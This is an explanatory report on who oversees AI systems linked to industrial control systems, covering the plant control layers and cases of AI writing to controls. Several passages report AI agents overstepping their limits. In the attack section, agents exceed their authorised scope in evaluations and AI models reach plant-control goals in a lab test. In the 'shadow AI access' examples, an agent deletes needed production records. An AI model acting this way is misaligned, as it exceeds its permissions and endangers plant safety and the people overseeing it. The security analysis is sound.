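# Who Oversees AI Systems Connected to Industrial Control Systems

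## Plant controls, office networks and the AI that connects them

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or the treatment of drinking water, within set limits. Early control systems had no link to office computers. The companies that run the plants have since connected the two for commercial reasons, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now draw on office data and influence what the plant does. A mistake by the AI, or an intruder who takes control of it, can cause a fire or a toxic release. The people who understand the software, the network and the process usually work in different departments, so the company has to decide who oversees the AI and who may stop it.

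Information technology (IT) means the networks and software that run the business, such as email, finance, orders and cloud services. Operational technology (OT) means the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, and industrial control systems are its core. According to the September 2023 security guide from NIST, the US standards institute, much of today's OT came from adding IT to machinery that once had mechanical or analogue controls. Low-cost Ethernet and internet protocols replaced proprietary ones, which made OT systems easy to access remotely and less isolated.

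IT and OT systems still operate under different constraints. An IT department can reboot a server or install a patch at short notice, but plant staff often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Plants also keep equipment for 10 to 15 years, while offices replace it after three to five. According to NIST, information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, whereas in OT environments safety comes first and confidentiality last.

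### One control loop

A hypothetical chemical plant has a single reactor. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the mixture gets hotter, so the temperature can rise out of control if cooling falls behind. Chilled water flows through a jacket around the reactor to remove heat, and a valve controls the flow.

A sensor measures the temperature of the mixture and sends the reading to a controller, the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value, which here is 80 °C. If the reading is 82 °C, the control algorithm calculates how much further the valve should open, and the controller sends that command to an actuator, the part that moves the valve. More water flows, the mixture cools, and the sensor sends a new reading, which starts the cycle again. Engineers call this a closed loop because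 the result of each action feeds back into the next one. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

Loops can also be nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of the next. Chemical plants commonly do this with a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their readings. Anyone who can change the setpoint can therefore heat or cool the reactor without sending a command to the valve. Write access is the ability to change a setpoint, a command or the control logic, rather than only read data.

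The control-room operator watches the process on screens, adjusts setpoints and responds to alarms. If the reactor reaches 95 °C, an alarm sounds, and the operator can lower the setpoint, cut the flow of raw material, or switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly.

If none of that works and the process reaches a dangerous limit, a separate safety instrumented system brings it to a safe state. This system has its own sensors, its own computer (the logic solver) and its own valves or switches. In the hypothetical plant, it shuts off the raw material and opens an emergency cooling line at 110 °C, whatever the cause of the rise. The separation is meant to keep a fault in the ordinary controls from disabling the last automatic defence against that fault. Companies historically kept safety instrumented systems physically apart from the rest of the control system, with no network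 link. Some modern products combine control and safety functions and let them exchange data. NIST points out that the safety part of such a product must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems.

### The Purdue model and the buffer network

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe the layers between plant equipment, such as a valve, and head office. The model sorts a company's devices and networks into six levels. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* traces it to Purdue University in the early 1990s, where its creators wanted to organize the relationship between control systems and business networks. They did not design it as a security model.

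The levels also show roughly where AI is already used or might be. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in OT with partner agencies in their own countries and five others. The guidance lists example uses by level. The reactor column below is hypothetical.

| Level | What sits there | At the reactor | An AI use from the joint guidance |
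|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, cooling valve | None of its own; readings from here train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Computers that automate one process | The controller that holds 80 °C | A small pre-trained model detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and supervisory control for one process | The control-room display | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
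| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Years of reactor temperatures | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4: business networks | Office IT at the site | Customer orders | Language models and AI agents improve business workflows |
| 5: enterprise networks | Corporate data centres and services | Energy purchasing | Analysis of OT and IT data together to detect threats |

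The agencies treat levels 4 and 5 as one, so both of the last two uses belong to either level.

Diagrams of the model differ in the middle levels. According to Tripwire's *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)*, some put the control-room screens at level 3, while the original 1990 publication put the operator's console at level 1. Two departments that agree to keep an AI system "at level 3" may therefore mean different machines.

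Companies commonly place a buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4, although the Purdue model does not include one. Firewalls control the traffic on both sides. A plant server sends a copy of its readings to the buffer and office systems collect it there, so no connection runs directly between the plant and the office. NIST advises firewall rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so that a level 4 device has no direct path to levels 2, 1 or 0. A stricter alternative is the data diode, a gateway whose hardware can pass data in only one direction.

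Experts disagree about whether six levels still describe a plant with cloud services. According to the SANS Institute, Brad Hegrat declared the model essentially dead in a debate at a 2019 industry conference, saying "convergence killed it". Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably dead but defended the hierarchy. Langill's point matters more for oversight, because devices lower in the hierarchy generally have more access to the critical process and fewer protections of their own, regardless of how the network is laid out.

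### Functional safety and security

Functional safety is the part of protecting people, property and the environment that depends on control and safety equipment working correctly. Security protects systems and data against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. The two often support each other, since an intruder with write access to a controller can create a physical hazard, but they can also conflict.

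Suppose the reactor passes 95 °C at three in the morning and the control-room operator, under stress, mistypes the password several times. The software locks the account for fifteen minutes. This lockout makes sense in an office because it stops somebody who is guessing passwords, but in the control room it shuts out the one person who can cut the flow of raw material.

NIST says that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Its guide lets a company exempt continuously used control-room accounts from lockouts and instead record failed login attempts and alert security staff, while keeping the limits on attempts for administrator accounts and engineering workstations. The company can also remove screen locks where an emergency would require an immediate response, provided it controls who can enter the room. Anyone who gets in can then use an unlocked console, so security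 depends partly on door locks and guards.

The same conflict appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), the Indian edition of the international standard IEC 62443-3-3. According to the standard, security measures for control systems should not have the potential to interrupt essential functions, including emergency procedures, but IT security measures "as often deployed" do. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report, treats safety and security as separate domains and places the risk assessments of both inside a broader one. Someone then has to do that broader assessment, and it doesn't obviously belong to either a safety department or a security department.

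### Predictive models, language models and AI agents

Under a broad definition, AI has run plants for decades. CISA and ASD's ACSC count the fixed logic in controllers and one class of safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn. Their guidance focuses on AI that does learn, because it raises harder safety and security questions.

A predictive model learns from past data to estimate things such as the temperature in ten minutes or the chance that a pump fails this month. It can lose accuracy when the plant changes and current readings no longer resemble the data it learned from. A language model generates a response to a request in ordinary language. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, and it can produce false statements that sound true. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to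 make safety decisions" in OT. They expect language models to be used mostly at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and predictive models at levels 0 to 3.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools. The model may be a language model, a predictive model or a combination. Software is an agent only if it can act, so the same temperature model can provide advice in one installation and be part of an agent in another.

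### The reactor's AI system and the people around it

The hypothetical plant adds an AI system that reads customer orders and energy prices from the office network and receives reactor readings through the buffer network. A hotter reactor makes product faster but needs more chilled water, and the chillers run on electricity. The system searches for the temperature that fills the orders at the lowest cost. In the first version, it proposes a setpoint, which the control-room operator accepts or rejects. In the second, it has write access and sets the temperature itself, within a range of 70 to 90 °C.

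The second form adds an outer control loop whose inputs include the price of electricity. NIST's firewall rule governs which machines may exchange messages, but does not by itself govern the effect of a permitted message. A level 5 price feed therefore still influences a level 1 controller, even when the setpoint passes through every approved stage.

The people around the reactor are:

- the plant manager, who runs the site and its budget;
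- the process safety engineer, who studies how the reactor could cause a fire, explosion or release, and what would prevent it;
- the control engineer, who designs and adjusts the control loops;
- the control-room operator, who runs the process during a shift;
- the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who heads the company's cybersecurity;
- the data-science team, which trains the model on the plant's data and checks its accuracy;
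- the vendor, which supplies the AI software and its updates.

They are formally part of the control system. ISASecure, which certifies products against the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards, says the standards define such a system as a "collection of personnel, hardware, software and policies".

"Responsible" and "accountable" describe different duties, though everyday speech treats them as synonyms. The people responsible for a task do the work, while the person accountable for it answers for the outcome and makes the final decision. When the plant replaces a temperature sensor, a technician is responsible for fitting it and the control engineer for checking its readings, while one manager is accountable for whether the reactor restarts. Several people can easily share responsibility, but accountability is hard to share because if two people have the final say and disagree, neither can settle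 the matter. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out blaming the software but doesn't specify which person makes the final decision.

Suppose the AI system has write access and the energy supplier changes the unit of its price feed from megawatt-hours to kilowatt-hours. A price of 80 becomes 0.08. The system now treats electricity as almost free, so it holds the reactor at 90 °C day and night. It is August, the cooling water is warm, and deposits have built up inside the jacket.

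The plant manager sees production ahead of schedule. The control-room operator sees a reading of 90 °C against a setpoint of 90 °C, and no alarm. The loop looks well tuned to the control engineer because it holds its target closely. The CISO's staff find a known server with valid credentials on an approved connection, and no intruder. The data-science team could spot the odd price in its logs, but cost per tonne, its measure of success, is the lowest it has ever been, and nobody on the team knows about the deposits. The vendor has never seen the plant's cooling records, though it knows that its software accepts any positive price.

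The process safety engineer could recognise the danger. The reaction produces heat faster at 90 °C than at 80 °C. If cooling failed, the temperature would reach 110 °C sooner and be rising faster at that point, perhaps too fast for the emergency cooling to stop. But the engineer's last study of the reactor assumed a steady 80 °C, and nobody has told them that the setpoint now changes with the price of electricity.

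## How an AI system comes to reach plant controls

The price-feed error endangered the reactor because the AI system could write a setpoint. If the system had only displayed a suggestion, the control-room operator might have asked why it suggested 90 °C for the third day in a row. A company can give an AI system anything from a copy of old readings to the ability to rewrite a controller's program. The table sorts this access into five levels, with examples from the hypothetical reactor.

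| Degree of reach | What goes in | What comes out | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing exported data | Copies of past readings and maintenance records | A forecast or report | Persuade staff to put off cleaning the cooling jacket |
| Advising a person | Current readings and alarms | A suggested setpoint on the control-room screen | Lead the operator to heat the reactor when it needs cooling |
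| Writing after approval | Current readings, then a person's yes or no | A setpoint that the software sends once someone approves it | Reach the controller if the person approves without checking |
| Writing within limits unaided | Current readings, customer orders and energy prices | A setpoint or valve position that nobody reviews first | Hold the reactor at the worst permitted value until somebody notices |
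| Changing control logic | Current readings and the controller's program | A new version of the program | Change how the controller reacts to every later reading |

### From analysis to control logic

An AI system that works on exported data cannot open a valve, so its mistakes reach the plant slowly, through the people who read its output. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes an agent that finds that a machine's failures follow operating cycles rather than elapsed time, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. If the agent has mistaken a coincidence for a pattern, a pump may run too long without service, but the maintenance staff have weeks to notice. Planning software works at a similar distance from the equipment. The automation vendor Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December that users could direct an AI agent to prepare refinery plans and help with crude oil purchases.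 A bad plan could leave a refinery with oil poorly suited to its equipment, though planners and engineers would handle the plan before any oil flowed.

In July, Emerson (2026) introduced five agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water companies. The agents recommend actions on the screens that operators already use, so operators can act on the advice faster. Emerson says that operators always retain command. One agent summarises and ranks alarms when hundreds arrive together. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails at such a time and the agent ranks that alarm twentieth. The operator may deal with nineteen less urgent problems while the temperature rises, even though the agent has no write access.

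Advice and approval look much alike to the control-room operator, but only approval requires the AI to have write access to the control system. With advice, the operator types the suggested setpoint into the control system. With approval, the operator presses "accept" and the software sends the value. Unless the controller or another separate device enforces the approval, a programming error or an intruder on the AI's server could send a setpoint that nobody approved. An operator who has accepted two hundred sensible suggestions also probably won't study the next one for long.

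Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes two ways an AI system can write to plant controls unaided: it can enter target values, called setpoints, for existing control loops, or it can set the valve itself. In a reactor, an AI that enters setpoints leaves the ordinary control loop in place, so if the AI stops working, the controller keeps using the last target it received. An AI that sets the valve replaces that loop. If it stops, the valve may stay where it was while the reaction speeds up, so the plant needs a way to return control to the old loop or to a person.

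Limits reduce the harm in both cases, but only if the engineers who set them considered the right conditions. The price-feed error left the setpoint within its permitted range, but 90 °C was acceptable only with a clean cooling jacket. Even within that range, an AI could raise the setpoint from 70 to 90 °C in one step unless somebody had also limited the rate of change.

Changing control logic is harder to supervise because mistakes can go unnoticed. Anyone in the control room can read a wrong setpoint, but a wrong instruction for handling a failed sensor may have no effect for years, until a sensor fails. If the program also contains the AI's own limits, an AI that can edit the program can remove them. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a firm that builds industrial control systems, think agents that update control logic in real time without a person are a longer-term prospect. Before that,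 they expect agents to test new logic in a simulated copy of the plant and log their reasoning for engineers to review. They also expect human oversight to remain in hazardous plants, since mathematical models that work well in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

### A distillation column under AI control

Some plants already let AI adjust controls without an operator's help. At Yokkaichi in Japan, an AI system from Yokogawa has controlled a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Staff had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or snow could upset the balance. Conventional automatic control had not worked well enough, so before the AI system took over, operators adjusted two valves by hand.

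Yokogawa and JSR, the company that then owned the plant, began the project in August 2020. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from a score for each result which actions work well. Trial and error on a working column would be dangerous, so the software learned on a simulator the companies had built from the plant's design information. The companies then compared its choices with live data and with past operating data, including data from periods when things had gone wrong. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at this stage typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI received direct control of the valves only afterwards.

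The AI ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that the products met their specifications and that staff essentially only had to monitor. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, after almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, would formally adopt the system. The two companies reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, which doesn't show how the AI would compare with a better conventional controller.

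The safeguards did not depend on the AI working correctly:

- The companies ran the AI through the plant's existing control system and kept its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.
- The plant has safety instrumentation, and staff can stop the AI and return to normal operation.
- The AI model works within plus or minus 5% of the target liquid level.
- The companies planned in advance how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

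JSR evaluated safety and considered what safety systems the AI would need, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI.

Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they weren't worried about letting AI control the plant, because they could stop it. One of them also recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. The operators were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it, but apparently weren't sure the decision was theirs.

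Yokogawa's accounts also differ about the AI model used after the shutdown. In the 2023 announcement, the companies said that the same model could remain in use after they modified the plant during the shutdown. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, saw this as a sign of robustness. According to the later customer account, a new version of the model with higher stability went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements could be true if the old version would still have worked, but a reviewer would need to know which version produced the year of results.

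In that customer account, Yokogawa describes the AI as still in use and a routine part of operations. The account is undated, so it doesn't establish that the AI was still running in late 2026. The staff it quotes wanted to narrow the variation in liquid level to about 2% and use the AI in the next stage of rubber production, which they expected to be difficult.

A second deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) introduced the agents in three phases, again after training them on a simulator, and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. The company reported that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed much less manual intervention. In October 2025, Aramco and Yokogawa were still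 evaluating the system in detail.

The vendor and its customers reported these results, and they have reason to publicise success. Still, the results show that companies have put AI in direct control of working plants. Both projects are simpler than the hypothetical reactor in one respect, because Yokogawa describes AI that manages a process without using customer orders or a live price feed.

### Access that nobody approved

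JSR and Yokogawa spent about a year and a half testing their AI and deciding how much it should control. An AI system can also gain access to plant controls without anyone deciding this.

Suppose the control engineer at the reactor has an AI assistant on a laptop that can open files and run programs. The engineer uses it to tidy up a report, then later logs in to the plant's engineering workstation from the same laptop and leaves the session open. The assistant works with the engineer's permissions, so it may now be able to act wherever the engineer can. If it did, the plant's logs would show a valid user on an approved connection.

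*Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, calls this "shadow AI access" and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster. The agent deletes large files that look unused from a shared plant drive, but they are production records the company needs for compliance reviews. In the second, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update and asks an agent for help. On its advice, she removes the update, which restores the connection but also brings back the security weakness the update had fixed. Neither example involves an attacker, and both people had permission to do what they did.

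An AI assistant that inherits its user's access can immediately gain the highest level of access to plant controls. A control engineer's account can often change control logic, so an assistant that uses the account, even one the engineer regards as a writing aid, may have more power over a reactor than an optimisation system that managers spent a year approving. A chatbot that only returns text does not have this power, but untested logic still reaches the process if the engineer copies the chatbot's code into a controller.

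Krans and Idzikowski write that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools, often without clear rules about how the tools may interact with critical systems. Neither their work nor the opinion piece includes a count of such cases or documents an incident. The route is technically plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

Plants can also acquire AI when they update software they already own. Release R7.02 of Yokogawa's CENTUM control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard, according to the company's Japanese-language press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The Yokkaichi AI runs through an earlier CENTUM product. Emerson designed its Ovation agents to work with Ovation 4.0.

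A plant may install a new software release for a reason unrelated to AI, such as support for a current version of Windows. The people who approve the update check that the screens and controllers still work, but may not ask whether it includes AI that can write to the control system. A function that comes as standard may be switched off at first, but the plant only has to change a setting to start using it. Previously, it would have had to buy and install a separate product.

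Vendors can make this less likely through product design. Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS* describes an ABB control system that keeps AI decision support in a digital environment separate from the control layer. Customers can add new functions through extension packs while staying on the same base version. This makes it easier to review an AI function separately from a routine update, but the two environments are still connected, and someone has to check what can pass between them.

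### Two-way cloud links and the SANS survey

A cloud service can gain write access gradually. Suppose the reactor's owner buys a service that predicts pump failures. The vendor installs a gateway that sends readings to its cloud servers, and the CISO's staff approve an outgoing connection. That connection can also carry replies, which the vendor uses to send updated models to the gateway. Two years later, the vendor adds an optimisation function that returns setpoints. The firewall still shows only the approved connection to the vendor. A data diode would have blocked the setpoints, but it would also have blocked the model updates.

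Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* reports on a 2026 survey about AI threats to operational technology by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. If both figures have the same base, no more than 48% could say that their AI had no write access.

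This uncertainty may arise because a typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment. Michael Hoffman, the report's author, found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to control systems. At the reactor, the AI company might document the values its software calculates, the cloud host its encryption, and the automation vendor the commands the controller accepts. Even if all three documents were accurate, the plant manager could read them and still not know whether a calculation in the cloud can change the temperature. A contract can make one of the parties responsible for answering that question.

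An intruder who took over such a path could push a setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb. Either could cause an unplanned shutdown or trigger the safety system. Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller, including limits on values and on how fast they change.

The survey also covered attacks:

- 44% named devices reachable from the internet as an initial way in, up from 33% in 2025.
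- 58% said they had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection in OT.
- 18% were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.
- One in five had encountered deepfakes aimed at site personnel.

The last figure matters for oversight because plant staff often approve field changes and late-night remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. The malware figure needs more caution because respondents may struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI.

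Help Net Security gives no sample size for this AI survey. Its article *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 696 practitioners took part in a general industrial security survey SANS also ran in 2026, but that number does not apply to the AI survey. The event page for the AI results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), thanks a sponsor and lists a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as co-presenter. Security vendors benefit when companies worry about attacks, which is a reason to treat the threat figures carefully, but perhaps less of a reason to doubt that many companies don't know what their AI can write to. Without a sample size or selection method, the percentages are best read as a sign that the problem exists, rather than as a measure of all industry.

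A second survey of companies, on AI in OT security, supports the same conclusion. Takepoint Research ran it with sponsorship from two security vendors and the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had a formal, reviewed map of which AI decisions could directly change a physical process, affect a safety system or interrupt operations. Only 5% had an AI agent in production for OT security, so some companies without a map may have had little to put in one. But 37% of organisations in the SANS survey were using or piloting AI in operations, and those organisations do need such a map.

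### Attacks, laboratory tests and agents that exceeded their scope

AI can also try to reach plant controls because an intruder directs it there or because an agent goes beyond its task. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) reports on a test that the consultancy Booz Allen published in October 2026. AI models met every objective across eight attack scenarios in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory and had real controllers. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, one run took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to the control zone, and in the last test a model moved a robotic arm. The rules required human approval before any physical action. On 6 May 2026, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026),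 the industrial security company Dragos reported a real intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown intruder used commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility. One model identified a gateway between the office network and the plant as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. The attempts to get through it failed. AI agents also exceeded their authorised scope in tests at AI companies during 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers a similar disclosure about misconfigured evaluations.

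None of these cases is known to have reached the controls of a working plant. Booz Allen's models operated real industrial equipment, but only in the laboratory. In the six months before Help Net Security's report on that test, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. AI has controlled working plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, but there the companies that ran the plants had chosen to connect it.

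## How companies divide IT and OT security

Connecting an AI system to a plant usually means opening a path through the buffer network between the plant and the office. Someone has to grant that access and pay for the firewalls, and someone should monitor the traffic afterwards. A company can give these jobs to the IT department, give them to the plant, or divide them between the two. The table shows four simplified arrangements, which a real company may combine.

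| | Separate IT and OT teams | One team under the CISO | Engineering or operations in charge | Central policy with site security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | IT security answers to the CISO, OT security to the plant manager | All security staff answer to the CISO | OT security answers to the plant manager or a vice-president of operations | Site staff answer to both the CISO and the plant manager |
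| Budget holder | Each department pays for its own side | The CISO | The plant | The CISO pays for shared tools, the plant for its own equipment |
| Who grants access | Each team, for its own firewall | The CISO's team | The control engineer or plant manager | Site security staff, within the central policy |
| Who watches the buffer network | IT watches the office side, OT the plant side | The CISO's monitoring centre | Plant engineers, alongside other work | The central monitoring centre, which calls the site about alarms |
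| Typical failure | Each team assumes that the other has checked the middle | Staff apply office rules without knowing the process | Engineers leave weak access in place to keep production running | The two bosses disagree and the decision stalls |

### A new link for the reactor's AI

The AI at the hypothetical reactor receives customer orders in a file once a day. The sales department wants to offer rush deliveries, so the data-science team asks for a live link between the AI and the order system on the office network. With that link, a large rush order could raise the reactor's setpoint within a minute.

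Several people have knowledge relevant to the request. The CISO's staff can judge whether an intruder on the office network could use the link to reach the plant. The control engineer knows how often the setpoint can change before the temperature starts to swing. The process safety engineer can work out whether the emergency cooling would still stop the reaction if the temperature changed several times a shift.

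Where IT and OT security are separate, the data-science team sends its connection request to IT security, which checks the encryption and the login and opens the office-side firewall. OT security then gets a request to open the plant-side firewall for a connection that IT has already approved. It agrees after confirming that the traffic ends at the AI's server rather than at a controller. Both teams have done their jobs, but IT security doesn't know that the server can write setpoints, OT security doesn't know who can enter orders, and neither has an obvious reason to call the process safety engineer. The servers inside the buffer network may also lack an owner, because IT staff consider them plant equipment and OT staff consider them office equipment. One clear benefit of the separation is that an intruder who steals an IT administrator's password can't use it to open both firewalls.

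A single team under the CISO can see the whole path from the order system to the AI. It can refuse the link, or require a relay server in the buffer network, without negotiating with another department. Its mistakes are more likely to come from applying office IT practices to the plant. The team may approve the link because it meets a security policy that doesn't address cooling. It may also schedule the AI's server for automatic monthly restarts, one of which happens while the reactor is heating up.

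If engineering or operations runs security, the data-science team takes the request to the control engineer, who asks how fast the setpoint will move and limits it to 1 °C every ten minutes. The process safety engineer works in the same building and will probably hear about it. Risks from the office network get less attention. Three hundred sales staff can enter orders, some from their own phones, so someone with a stolen sales password could now change a reactor's temperature. The plant manager, whose bonus depends on output, has a reason to agree quickly. Once the link is open, its alerts go to the control engineer, who reads them between other jobs. Parsons (2025) nonetheless argues in *2025 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Budget*, a survey report for the SANS Institute, that engineers should lead the collaboration with IT's support, because control systems are the engineers' domain.

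Where a central team sets policy, the request goes to a security officer at the site. The policy requires both a security review and the plant's agreement for any link from the office to a system with write access. The officer can talk to the control engineer and the process safety engineer in person, so all the relevant questions have a fair chance of coming up. But the officer works for both the CISO and the plant manager. If the CISO asks for six weeks to test the order system and the plant manager wants the link before the next rush order, one likely result is a "temporary" firewall rule that nobody removes. A written rule about whose decision is final would prevent this, although the company would still have to choose who should own the AI system itself.

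Unclear roles can also delay the response to an intrusion. In an article for the SANS Institute (2025), Parsons described a year of fieldwork at factories, ports, substations and other sites. He wrote that many organisations still had unclear roles between OT, IT, engineering and security teams. During exercises and real incidents, people hesitated because they didn't know who led the containment or who had the authority to isolate a control system. Parsons gives no count of these cases, and he runs a firm that works on industrial security, but his description is based on watching teams make decisions.

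### Fortinet's survey on ownership

Fortinet, which sells network security products, commissions an annual survey on who is ultimately responsible for OT security. For its *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report*, a research company surveyed more than 700 managers and executives at companies with over 1,000 staff, mainly in manufacturing and energy. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer. Fortinet counts the CISO and the chief security officer together, and some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

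| Owner of OT security | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO or chief security officer | 16% | 34% | 38% | 52% | 40% |
| Chief information officer | 19% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 4% | 5% | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Chief operating officer | 2% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Another top executive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Vice-president or lower | 59% | 53% | 42% | 5% | 19% |

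*OT Security Responsibility Is Elevating to Executive Leadership* (Alger, July 2025) reported Fortinet's finding that responsibility for OT security was continuously rising within executive ranks. In the next survey, the CISO's share fell by 12 points, even though 80% of the 2025 respondents had said their company would move OT security under the CISO within twelve months. In 2026, 81% said the same.

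Stated plans predict the next year's ownership poorly, although Fortinet questions a new sample each year, so the figures can't show whether particular companies abandoned their plans. The 2026 answers are also hard to reconcile. At most 10% of respondents said that OT security was already under the CISO, yet 40% named the CISO or chief security officer as its owner. If 81% were planning the move, at least 21% of respondents must have both planned it and named one of these officers as the owner. Perhaps some of them meant that the CISO was answerable for OT security while the staff still worked for the plant.

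Fortinet explains the fall as a sign of maturity, saying that top executives have reduced the risk so far that they can hand responsibility back to vice-presidents. A year earlier, the company had linked maturity to a rise in executive responsibility. Digital IT News' *Fortinet 2025 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report Released* (2025) quotes Nirav Shah, a senior vice-president at Fortinet, who presented that rise alongside an increase in self-reported maturity. Because Fortinet has linked maturity to both a rise and a fall, its explanation needs some independent support.

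In Fortinet's survey, the share of respondents who rated their security processes at the highest level of maturity fell from 49% in 2025 to 17% in 2026. The share at the lowest level, where processes are disorganised and undocumented, rose from 1% to 5%, and the share at the next level up rose from 5% to 17%. Fortinet says that companies now understand their weaknesses better and have corrected ratings that were too generous. If so, the high ratings of 2025 were poor evidence of maturity. The share of respondents reporting between one and nine intrusions also rose, from 47% to 71%, which Fortinet attributes partly to better detection.

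A fairer test would compare companies within the same year. If Fortinet is right, companies that have put a vice-president in charge of OT security should have stronger processes and fewer serious incidents than the others. The report doesn't make this comparison. In its advice on incident response, Fortinet gives a simpler explanation, writing that the growing seniority of decision-makers indicates that many organisations "are still working out how to address OT cybersecurity." Companies that haven't settled the question might well give responsibility to a more senior executive one year and a less senior one the next.

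Changes in the sample probably explain some of the movement. Fortinet surveyed 558 people in 2025 and more than 700 in 2026, and chief information officers rose from 3% to 11% of respondents. The share of respondents whose control systems were less than five years old doubled from 20% to 40%. Plants replace this equipment slowly, so a change in the kind of company that answered seems more likely than that many replacements in twelve months. The same doubt applies to the vice-presidents, whose share fell from 42% to 5% in one year and then almost quadrupled.

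Fortinet also has a commercial interest in its explanation of the figures. The report recommends that companies consolidate their vendors and buy an integrated security platform, which Fortinet sells, and more than half of the respondents make the final decision on OT purchases. Springer (2026), Fortinet's senior marketing director for OT, promoted the survey in *While OT security is maturing, risk is not slowing down* as evidence that organisations were becoming more diligent. This is a reason to separate the ownership figures from Fortinet's explanation, though it doesn't make the figures false. CISOs owned OT security more often in 2026 than in 2022, if the samples are at all comparable, but 60% of respondents still named somebody else.

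The person who formally owns OT security also may not be able to see what is happening on those systems. Only 14% of the 2026 respondents said their central security operations could see all of the company's OT systems, and 23% said they could see about half. A CISO in the second group could be responsible for securing the reactor's new link without being able to see the server at the plant end.

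### Who controls the money

The SANS survey that Parsons wrote up in March 2025 covered budgets instead. It had more than 180 respondents, many of them security or IT managers, whereas Fortinet's respondents mostly worked in plant or manufacturing operations. About 37% said that IT and OT shared the security budget for control systems, 31% said that IT controlled it, and 26% said that OT did. The gap between IT and OT is about nine people, and OT appears to lead in the survey's breakdown by company size, so the survey is not good evidence that either department usually controls the budget.

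These percentages don't measure how common each of the four arrangements is, because two separate teams can share a budget, and so can a CISO and a plant manager who jointly supervise the site's security staff. The figures do suggest that a CISO can be responsible for OT security that someone else funds. Only 27% of the SANS respondents said that the CISO or chief security officer had the main responsibility for setting the overall security budget, while Fortinet's survey, carried out in the same month, found that those executives were in charge of OT security at 52% of companies. The surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

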